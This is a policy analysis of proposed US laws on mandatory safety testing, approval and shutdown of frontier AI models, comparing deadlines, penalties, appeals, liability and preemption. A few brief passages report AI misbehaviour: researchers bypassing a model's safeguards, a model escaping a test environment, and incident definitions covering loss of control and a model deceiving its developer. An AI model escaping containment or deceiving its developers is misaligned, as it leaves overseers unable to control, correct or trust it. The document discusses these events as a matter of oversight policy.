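A binding rule needs a standard that separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones, a deadline for the testers, and a named official or body that decides. It should also specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision, how the developer can appeal, and the penalty for ignoring the decision. Developers must also report incidents after release, because a model that passed may still be dangerous.

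Several bills in Congress would create at least part of such a rule, though none is law. They differ most in whether anyone has to approve a model before its release.

### The main federal proposals

| Proposal | Who tests | When | Who can stop a release | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Before deployment | Nobody, once the developer takes part | Introduced September 2025 |
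| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | NSA | Access at least 21 days before release | Nobody, once the NSA has had its 21 days | Introduced 21 July |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (Obernolte and Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | At least every six months, with no wait before release | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Introduced 23 July; in House Energy and Commerce |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | NSA | 30 days before release, plus up to 30 more | NSA, through its recommendations, if it meets the deadline | Introduced 10 November; in two House committees |
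| FRONTIER Act as revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No licence needed before release | Commerce Department, if the model is dangerous | Outlined 19 November |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Before release | A new Commerce Department regulator, by withholding approval | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Before internal use and before release | Commerce secretary | Discussion draft |

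Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make developers join a testing programme at the Energy Department before deploying an advanced system. A developer that deployed without joining would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill does not require a passing result, so a developer could do badly in the tests and still release the model.

Warner's July bill has the same gap. As introduced in the U.S. Senate, it would have the NSA share "voluntary security guidance" after receiving the model and its weights, which the developer could ignore. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) dates the bill to 21 July, the day OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach.

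MeriTalk reports that under the American AI Security Act, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations on a model before deploying it. The same review would apply to substantially modified versions.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), is the closest to aviation regulation because a developer would need approval for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call the bill a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That seems a fair reading after the blocking of Mythos and Fable.

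They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the recent proposals. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models grow in capability or how much computation and other resources go into developing them, and require set levels of human oversight. CAISI could use these powers to forbid fully automated AI research. One of the bill's sponsors, Rep. Celeste Maloy of Utah, is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three newest proposals. Warner has a different bill also called the SAFE AI Act.

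Some other bills do not depend on a test result. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast. Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar have announced a bill to permanently ban the development of "superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, WLRN reports.

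### Standards and decision-makers

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets a loose standard. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This principle is sensible but would be very hard to apply when a biological test gives an unclear result.

Suppose a model's benefits are worth $5 billion a year and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. A verifier who puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 would calculate an expected loss of $1 billion a year and pass the model. Another who puts it at 1 in 1,000 would calculate $10 billion and fail it. Both estimates could easily fit the same evidence, so the decision might depend more on who the verifier is than on the test result.

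Trahan's revised version still has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, whereas the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards.

A narrower standard would give verifiers less room to disagree. A regulator could decide, for instance, that a model that substantially helps beginners make a known pathogen may go on sale only if testers have failed to get past its safeguards in 3,000 varied attempts. The number is arbitrary, but a developer would know the requirement before the test, and a second team could check whether the model met it.

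Bills also have to choose whether technical staff or politicians decide. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license the verifiers and read their reports. But only the commerce secretary could order a developer to stop, even against the under secretary's advice. If the department had published methods for technical assessments, the secretary would have to use them to prepare one before issuing a final order. The secretary could avoid this requirement by not publishing any methods.

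One can reasonably argue that someone who answers to the president should make a decision this expensive. But companies may lobby the secretary, or the secretary may punish a company the president dislikes. Requiring the technical assessment in every case, and publishing as much of it as secrecy allows, would make either abuse easier to spot.

The original FRONTIER Act would also restrict the government by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Department again used export controls to block a model mainly on that ground, the block would be unenforceable. This protection for developers may help explain why a bill with such strong emergency powers attracted Republican cosponsors.

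### Deadlines and deemed clearance

The American AI Security Act contains a deemed clearance, which lets the developer deploy the model if the government's review is late.

The usual argument for such a rule is that an agency with no deadline has little reason to hurry. Officials take the blame for approving a dangerous model, but rarely for delaying a safe one. With no deadline, an administration could also hold back a company's model indefinitely without having to refuse it.

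Problems arise when the agency has too few testers. If 28 models a year needed a full review and the NSA had two teams, each taking 40 days per model, it could finish about 18 reviews a year. Under a deemed clearance, the other ten models would go on sale without a completed review. If developers had to wait instead, the backlog would grow by ten models every year.

Both outcomes are bad, but people are more likely to notice the backlog. Companies stuck in a queue would complain to Congress and might persuade it to pay for more testers. A company whose model went on sale without a full review would have no reason to complain, and the public might assume that the government had checked the model.

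Drafters could keep a deadline and still avoid the worst of these problems. The review period should begin only when the agency has the model and all the information it asked for, because otherwise a developer could use up the time by answering slowly. A model that did well in a short screening test could be cleared automatically at the deadline. An unresolved serious finding should prevent automatic clearance until a named official has ruled on it, so that the law does not depend on an official finding ways to restart the review period, as the FDA's reviewer did with thalidomide. The agency should also have to publish how many models it cleared by default.

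### A finding on day 25

A hypothetical case, in which each bill is in force and its testers are ready, shows how much the details matter. A company finishes a model on 1 March, gives the testers access the same day, and wants to release it as soon as the law allows. On 26 March, 25 days later, the testers find that the model helps beginners complete a step at which most attempts to make a dangerous virus would fail.

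| Bill | Earliest lawful release | Who can act on the finding | What happens if they are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act | 22 March | The company | The model stays on sale |
| American AI Security Act | 31 March, if the NSA neither finishes nor extends its review | The NSA, until 31 March, or 30 April with an extension | The company may release the model |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | 1 March | The commerce secretary | The model stays on sale |

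Under Warner's bill, the model has been on sale for four days when the NSA makes its discovery. The NSA can warn the company and suggest changes, but cannot make it withdraw the model. The result would be the same if the company had waited until May. Warner's other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, allows 45 days instead of 21, so the earliest release would be 15 April, but the extra time is useful only if someone has the power to act on what the testers find.

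Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA has five days left in its review on 26 March. It probably could not confirm a biological result in that time, so it would be sensible to extend the review to 30 April. It might then recommend that the company strengthen its filters and give only vetted laboratories access to the model's full biological abilities, and the company would generally have to comply before release. If the NSA were still debating its recommendations on 30 April, the company could release the model with the finding unresolved. It also matters a great deal whether the NSA could recommend that a model not be sold at all.

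The FRONTIER Act has no waiting period, so the company can start selling the model on 1 March as long as it publishes a report on the model by then. The company's verifier makes the finding on 26 March and has 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary if it judges the catastrophic risk to be imminent. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives defines an imminent risk only as "present or impending". A company would surely argue that nothing is impending until somebody tries to make the virus.

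Suppose the secretary rejects that argument and serves a provisional order on 30 March. The model has by then been available for 29 days. The rest of the timetable is tight:

- The company has until 9 April to ask for a hearing.
- If it asks on the last day, the secretary has until 9 May to decide the case.
- The provisional order lapses on 14 May.
- The secretary can issue a final order only after the hearing decision and while the provisional order is still in force, so there are five days in which to do it.
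- A final order issued on 12 May would last until 10 August, and the secretary could renew it for further periods of up to 90 days.

If the secretary missed 14 May, the company could sell the model again, and the secretary could not issue another provisional order unless the facts were materially different. The original FRONTIER Act therefore has something like a deemed clearance of its own. The secretary could avoid this by issuing the final order on the same day as the hearing decision.

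Under the MONITOR Act, the company would still be waiting for approval unless the regulator had already granted it. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would catch the problem even earlier, because they would test the model before the company's own staff could start using it.

The difference between these bills would be much larger if the company had published the weights. The FRONTIER Act order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly worked with them. Someone who had downloaded the weights in March and worked alone could keep using them.

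### Appeals and secret evidence

An authority that can stop a product worth billions of dollars will sometimes be wrong, so developers need a quick way to challenge its orders. The original FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for this among the bills with published text. The secretary must show at a hearing that adequate evidence supports the order. The developer can also ask for the order to be lifted, for instance after repairing a filter, and must get an answer within 14 days.

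After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Filing suit does not suspend the order, and the court can set it aside only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Judges would therefore ask whether the secretary had acted reasonably, not whether they would have made the same decision. Before the final order, a court could suspend the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company that was right to object could lose six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the case. That seems acceptable if the suspected danger is an epidemic, but not if officials start using the power for lesser risks.

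The bill deals badly with secret evidence. At a hearing, the secretary must give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied". If the weapons laboratories had found that a model could correct errors in a bomb design, the secretary would have to show the company details of bomb design or leave out the best evidence. The bill does not provide for showing such evidence only to company lawyers and engineers with security clearances. A better draft would allow this and let the judge examine the evidence in private, as American courts already do in some national security cases.

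### Penalties

Warner's July bill sets a minimum fine of $100,000 for each day a model is on sale in breach of the law. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing, or about $185 million a day. The minimum daily fine equals about 47 seconds of that revenue.

| Daily penalty | Where it appears | Share of Anthropic's daily revenue | Time needed to earn it |
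|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Secure A.I. Development Act, minimum | 0.05% | 47 seconds |
| $1 million | Risk Evaluation Act, minimum; FRONTIER Act, maximum for most violations | 0.5% | 8 minutes |
| $2 million | AI Kill Switch Act, maximum for most violations | 1.1% | 16 minutes |
| $10 million | FRONTIER Act, maximum for defying an emergency order | 5.4% | 78 minutes |
| $20 million | AI Kill Switch Act, maximum for defying an emergency order | 10.8% | 2 hours 36 minutes |

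A company deciding whether to break the law would compare the fine with the profit the illegal release would add, not with its total revenue. But even a 1% increase in Anthropic's revenue from a new model would be about $1.85 million a day, more than 18 times Warner's minimum. The FRONTIER Act's $10 million would deter a release that added less than about 5% to revenue, if the company were sure it would be caught.

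The $100,000 is only a minimum. But under the text in the U.S. Senate, the attorney general must first notify the company and allow it seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. If the company does both, it would apparently owe nothing. If the notice took 30 days to arrive, the company could sell the model for 37 days without a fine, taking in about $68 million at $1.85 million a day. A seven-day grace period is reasonable for a company that did not realise the law covered its model, but Congress should not offer it to one that knew.

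Fixed amounts also work badly for companies of such different sizes. A fine of $100,000 a day would hardly affect Anthropic, but it would be more than three times the daily revenue of a biology start-up that earns $10 million a year, or about $27,000 a day. The European Union avoids this problem by setting its maximum mostly as a share of turnover. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion. A fine of $100,000 a day would take 56 years to reach that sum, and a fine of $10 million a day would take nearly seven months.

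Other sanctions may work better than fines against a company this rich. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court that found a violation of an emergency order would have to issue an injunction. Anyone who wilfully violated the emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years, a penalty that executives could not pass on to shareholders. But only the US attorney general could enforce an emergency order, so an administration friendly with a developer could leave it unenforced. State attorneys general could sue over lesser violations, such as a missing report.

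### Incident reporting

The authority can use incident reports to check whether its earlier decisions were right. The original FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they know enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. They would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Lieu's bill would allow 15 days to report an incident. Warner's would only set up a voluntary system for sharing reports.

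The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident includes stolen or altered model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not a company's discovery that its model can help someone make a pathogen. The company would have to publish its assessment when it released the model, but if it kept the model for internal use, the government might learn of the discovery only from a quarterly summary.

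A simple rule could correct this omission by giving developers 72 hours to report any test result that crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, whether or not they plan to release the model. Officials could then make sure that the developer is guarding the model's weights properly, and warn other developers that their next models might cross the same threshold. The reports would have to be confidential at first, because attackers could use a public report to identify which model to steal.

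### The Senate talks and the new Congress

The most promising bipartisan effort of 2026 was in the Senate. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. Majority Leader Thune, Senator Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were among those involved. The talks then stalled. On 29 September, the day Trump signed the White House Accord, Cruz blocked Warner's bill for a 45-day review.

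Cruz is not against outside scrutiny. His preference for "independent judges" would fit the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act much better than a licensing office. But the phrase doesn't specify who would choose the judges or whether a developer would have to obey them. Democrats could accept independent judges and still disagree with Cruz about whether a bad verdict should stop a release.

Several House members hoped to act before the end of the year. Saxena reported in September that Obernolte wanted a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the parts of his AI package could reach a floor vote in December. Trahan has since rewritten the bill, and Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their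 successors. Lieu still wants his shutdown bill passed in the last weeks of this Congress and is drafting another on testing, audits and disclosure.

Any bill that has not become law by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats will be able to hold hearings and bring bills to a vote without Republican permission. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, where Cantwell is the senior Democrat.

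These majorities alone are not enough to make law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even with every Democrat in favour, a bill would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, though he might sign a bill that mostly wrote his Accord into law. The White House is already strengthening the Accord's promise of outside audits. Its SI Force, named after "super intelligence", has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues.

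Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Some of their incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because they want to keep control of the subject. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create openings but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. One such opening may be the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties.

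The debate has moved further on state law than on approval. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state rules. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

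California may therefore create a binding rule before Congress does. Governor Newsom has recommended that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown of a model and put every major developer under continuous independent evaluation. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Wiblin argues that the state is best placed to act in time because its governor and legislature broadly agree, while Congress does not yet have the votes to override a veto. He expects opponents would be more likely to challenge such a law in court than to get Congress to pass a law overriding it.

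Even if Congress passed a federal law quickly, it might take effect slowly. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after enactment, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. The original FRONTIER Act would be little faster, giving the department 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers. The largest developers would then have a year from when the first suitable verifier was licensed to hire one. If Congress passed either bill in March 2027, the main testing duties might not begin until about September 2028. Congress could shorten the wait by requiring developers to give CAISI the access they already grant voluntarily from the day the law passes, and introducing the verifiers later.

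## What mandatory testing costs and how it can fail

A well-drafted testing law could still fail in practice. For example, the agency might have too few testers, or a president might block a company's models because he disliked the company. Some critics conclude that testing should stay voluntary, while others would rely on lawsuits or licences.

### Too few testers

Suppose the law gives an agency 30 days to review each model and includes a deemed clearance, which clears a model automatically if the agency misses the deadline. If a review takes a team of eight people the full 30 days and models arrive at random times, any model that arrives while every team is busy goes on sale without a review.

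Telephone engineers worked out the mathematics a century ago, when they needed to know how many callers would find every line engaged. Let *a* be the average number of models that would be under review at once if there were always a free team, and *c* the actual number of teams. The share of models that escapes review is:

(aᶜ/c!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ/c!)

With 24 releases a year, *a* is 24 × 30/365, or about 1.97, and two teams would miss 40% of the models.

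| Teams (staff) | 12 releases a year | 24 releases a year | 48 releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (16) | 20% unreviewed | 40% | 61% |
| 3 (24) | 6% | 21% | 45% |
| 5 (40) | 0.3% | 4% | 19% |
| 8 (64) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3% |

Two teams can finish about 24 reviews a year, twice the number needed for 12 releases, but they would still miss a fifth of the models because some arrive close together. Each team would also be idle for more than half the year, and a budget official might conclude that the agency had too many testers. Releases would reach about 24 a year if five developers each released a model every eleven weeks. At 48 a year, two teams would miss most of the models, and the rule would have little effect.

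The share of models cleared by default is therefore a better warning sign than how busy the testers are. If developers had to book reviews in advance and the agency spaced them evenly, two teams could just about review all 24 models. Halving the time each review takes would cut the unreviewed share from 40% to below 20%.

More staff would help too. If each tester costs $500,000 a year, including computing and secure offices, CAISI could pay for two teams with its $10 million, or five with the $20 million in the pending House bill, if it did nothing else. Hiring enough experts may be difficult because AI companies pay far more.

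In June 2026, OpenAI proposed mandatory testing in a blueprint for a federal law, with a "deemed clearance" that would give developers automatic permission if the testers missed a deadline. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models but could not block them. Khan objects that the deemed clearance would weaken the requirement most when the testers were most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension after a missed deadline instead.

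Private verifiers could also be in short supply. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentary newsletter amuseonx, warns that if developers needed a verifier's approval before release, a shortage could work like a ban. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office check every year whether there were enough verifiers and what kept new ones out. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, expects competition to help, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier. But developers may also prefer verifiers who are less strict.

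### Delay

White House advisers including David Sacks have warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, according to Hindustan Times. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives a rough measure of the effect of a delay. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 30-day review would leave the best publicly available model about 1.2 points lower than it would otherwise be, or 2.3 points lower if progress were twice as fast.

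This lag does not grow with each release. Suppose a company releases six models a year and each waits 30 days for review. If the company keeps working on the next model during the review, its customers get each model a month late, but the models they use still improve by 14 points a year. If it had to stop work during every review, it would lose 180 days of work a year and make about half as much progress. A rule that delayed internal use would slow progress by an amount between these two, because developers use their newest models to help build the next ones.

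At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republicans Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed the need to stay competitive with China, MeriTalk reports. A one-month review would equal about a fifth of the five months between Mythos Preview and a Chinese model with comparable hacking ability. But a review before public release delays sales much more than research, and the government can study the model in the meantime. The concern about China is more serious if foreign customers switch to a Chinese model while they wait and never come back.

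Waiting is also expensive for the developer. If a new model would add 1% to Anthropic's revenue, a 30-day delay would cost the company about $56 million, far more than the evaluation itself is likely to cost. Developers should therefore be willing to pay for extra testers if that would shorten the wait.

People who defend computer networks may also be harmed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 19 days. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed its safeguards and got it to do forbidden cybersecurity tasks. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes an open letter in which more than 100 cybersecurity leaders objected that other models could already do the same tasks and that defenders routinely used such abilities.

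If they were right, the order took a tool away from defenders and hardly hindered attackers. Anthropic's own restriction of Mythos in April instead let selected companies use the model to repair their systems before attackers had it. A testing law could provide the same benefit by giving vetted defenders access during the review. A delay would most clearly be harmful if attackers already had comparable tools while defenders were still waiting.

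### Industry influence and political misuse

A regulator needs developers' help to write good tests, which gives developers a chance to shape them. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with industry. Khan accepts that some of this is unavoidable, but warns that an agency using industry's standards would lend the government's credibility to whatever the companies prefer. Khan proposes that the agency publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text.

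The Trump administration has considered a body with a formal role for industry. Tech Policy Press describes reports in July of a possible watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely regulate themselves. Senator Hawley, by contrast, would refuse companies any part in writing the rules. That would limit their influence, but it would also deprive the agency of much of the knowledge it needs.

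Outsiders would find it hard to tell good advice from lobbying. They should be suspicious if the agency raised a threshold without explanation just before a large developer's model would have crossed it. A public log of every change to the tests, and of who asked for it, would help them tell the difference.

Officials with the power to block models may also use it against a company they dislike, as the Fable episode suggests. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

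A White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". That may well be true, but the government published no criteria and lifted the order after a private agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials were responding to the model or to the company. Transformer reports that the administration also delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

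Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected expression. The Cato Institute, where Londoño works, thinks CAISI could do good in its present role as the main support for voluntary cooperation. But Anthropic already had a voluntary testing agreement with the Commerce Department when the department shut down the company's models.

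In *Congress Should Do Something*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same events. He expects that without legislation, officials will keep handling dangerous models case by case, under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. His argument is the stronger one, as long as the statute limits the power it creates. The statute could allow officials to block a model only for named capabilities, require a published summary of the test results, and forbid officials to consider the political slant of a model's output. A company could then challenge a block if no test result supported it, or if officials had not blocked a rival's very similar model.

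### False assurance and legal shields

A government certificate may make people less careful. Suppose an untested model has 100 dangerous faults, and hospitals catch 60 with their own checks, so 40 reach patients. Testing before release would remove 50 of the faults. But if the hospitals then stopped checking because the model had a certificate, the other 50 would all reach patients, 10 more than without testing.

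Developers could relax in the same way. If companies cut their own testing budgets soon after their models passed, or if certified models had as many incidents as uncertified ones, the certificate would do little good. The problem is worse when the certificate is based on paperwork. Bullock points out that xAI's safety framework complies with California's law even though it describes the company's precautions only in general terms. A useful certificate would list which abilities testers did and did not examine, and it would lapse when the company substantially changed the model.

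Congress would also have to decide how courts should treat a company that passed the tests. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors", rules that would protect companies that comply from lawsuits, but does not settle whether compliance would count as evidence of due care. Full protection would be a mistake, because a company that discovered a new flaw after passing would have less reason to fix it. Treating the result as evidence of due care, as California will do with its voluntary audits, would still reward companies that test. A company should lose that benefit if it withheld information from the testers.

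### Burdens on small firms

Khan calls the cost of audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it begins to compete with the largest developers. If a full evaluation cost $2 million, it would equal a fifth of yearly revenue for a start-up that brings in $10 million, but about 0.003% for Anthropic at its recent rate.

King answers that the FRONTIER Act reserves its most intensive assessment for very large developers. But exempting small firms altogether would be risky, because a small firm can build a dangerous biology model. It would be better to pay for testing from a common fund. If every developer contributed 0.1% of its revenue, the start-up would owe $10,000.

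A start-up may run out of money while it waits for approval, so small firms might need a guaranteed review date. The burden of testing is probably too high if many companies train models just below the threshold for testing, or if new companies stop entering the market.

### Federal and state rules

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, has divided Congress more than most questions about testing. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (2026), Londoño argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it is "unifying" and "preemptive", because differing state rules for other digital technologies have been costly and confusing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. This figure is weak evidence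 because nearly all of it, according to Broadband Breakfast, is extra tax revenue based on the assumption that AI would be adopted faster.

An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, makes the better argument that one state's rules on training AI models in effect apply everywhere, because a developer cannot split a model's training by state. By contrast, when California restricted the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, farmers could in theory have raised some pigs for California and others for the rest of the country.

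Opponents of preemption reply that there is less of a patchwork than industry suggests. States enacted 276 laws related to AI from 2023 to 2025, but only 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use it, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*. Some of the differences are also easy for companies to manage. *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, a lockestep1776 blog post, criticizes California and New York for setting different deadlines for reporting incidents, but a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one.

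Bullock supports a federal law but objects to broad preemption of state laws. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. He thinks courts would look at a law's effect as well as its wording, so the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, along with any new laws states might need from 2027 to 2029. He judged the draft harmful overall because of this clause, though he called its safety provisions the best yet proposed. King reports that Bullock later praised the FRONTIER Act, which preempts much less, as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

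At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia also opposed a three-year ban on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Like Londoño, Matt Schruers of the computer association wanted one national standard, and he said that inconsistent rules would burden small businesses most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct contradictions (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

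Khan warns that Congress could cancel state laws before the federal system is ready. Four years after a 2022 law required companies to report serious cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents count. State requirements should therefore stay in force until the matching federal ones take effect.

Letting states go further works well for disclosure and incident reports, but less well for approval. If all 50 states could veto a release, and each had an independent 2% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one would block it. Once a federal authority can approve models, it makes sense for only that authority to do so.

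### Liability and insurance

Hawley would rely mainly on the courts. The proposal he outlined in September would make companies liable for the actions of AI agents they designed recklessly, and users liable for reckless deployment. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards.

Civil liability would suit an incident like the breach of Hugging Face, where investigators could establish whose agents did the damage and the company could afford to pay. It would do much less to prevent an epidemic, because the damage could exceed the company's worth and investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion might contribute to a $10 trillion disaster and thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone would trace it to its model. Liability then gives the company a reason to spend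 only 1% of what prevention is worth to society. The threat of prison is also weak if nobody can trace the harm, and the threat of a lawsuit will not deter a user who wants to start an epidemic.

Liability for recklessness may even discourage testing, because a company could plead ignorance of abilities it had never looked for. Mandatory testing would weaken that defense by giving the company written results. Hawley's proposal would therefore work better alongside mandatory testing than as a replacement for it.

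Compulsory insurance would help when a company is too small to pay for the harm it causes. Congress could require a start-up worth $5 billion to carry $200 billion of cover, which would give its insurer a reason to inspect its models. Setting the premium would be hard because there is no record of AI catastrophes. The expected loss would be $200 million a year if the yearly chance of a full payout is 1 in 1,000, but only $20 million if it is 1 in 10,000. No insurer could cover $10 trillion, and a disaster that nobody traced to a model would not lead to a claim.

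A shared fund would partly solve the tracing problem. Operators of American nuclear plants must all contribute if an accident at any one plant causes damage beyond that plant's insurance. If all AI developers had to contribute after an attack that clearly involved an AI model, victims would not need to prove which model was used. But careful companies would pay for careless ones. Charging developers more if their models did badly in tests would reduce this unfairness, but that would again depend on good tests.

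### Charters and shutdown powers

Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a framework, not yet a bill, that would require every AI company to have a public charter, much as national banks do. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve smaller ones. Testing would be mandatory for high-risk systems, which would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

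Executives would have to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. This has an advantage over liability, because the crime is the false statement. A prosecutor would not need to wait for a disaster, trace it to a model or worry about whether the company could pay. The threat of prosecution might well have made someone at Boeing disclose the ten-second test result. But perjury requires a deliberate lie. An Anthropic executive who certified in March 2026 that no model had escaped a test environment would have been wrong about an incident in January. That would not have been perjury, because the company did not discover the incident until August.

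Withdrawing a company's charter for failing a test would be a strong sanction if an authority could do so regardless of the company's value. Having Congress vote on individual companies is the weakest part of the plan, since it would invite lobbying and political revenge. Whatever their merits, the framework's provisions on union board seats, copyright and data centre ownership would do little to stop anyone from building a weapon, and they would make the plan harder to pass.

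Shutdown powers can limit ongoing damage, whether or not the company could pay for it. In a continuing cyberattack, for example, switching off the model could prevent a great deal of harm. Jayapal's plan and Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act both include such powers, and Jayapal's plan would let federal safety inspectors order a shutdown directly.

A shutdown order would do little about a pathogen that someone had already made with the model's help, and nothing about stolen or downloaded copies of the model. If officials did not know which model an attacker was using, they would have to shut down several at once or leave them all running. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks depend on could also cause serious harm, so officials should practise shutdowns with the companies beforehand and make sure essential users have a substitute. A shutdown order raises the same danger of political misuse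 as the Fable order, so it should expire quickly unless officials can justify it to a judge.
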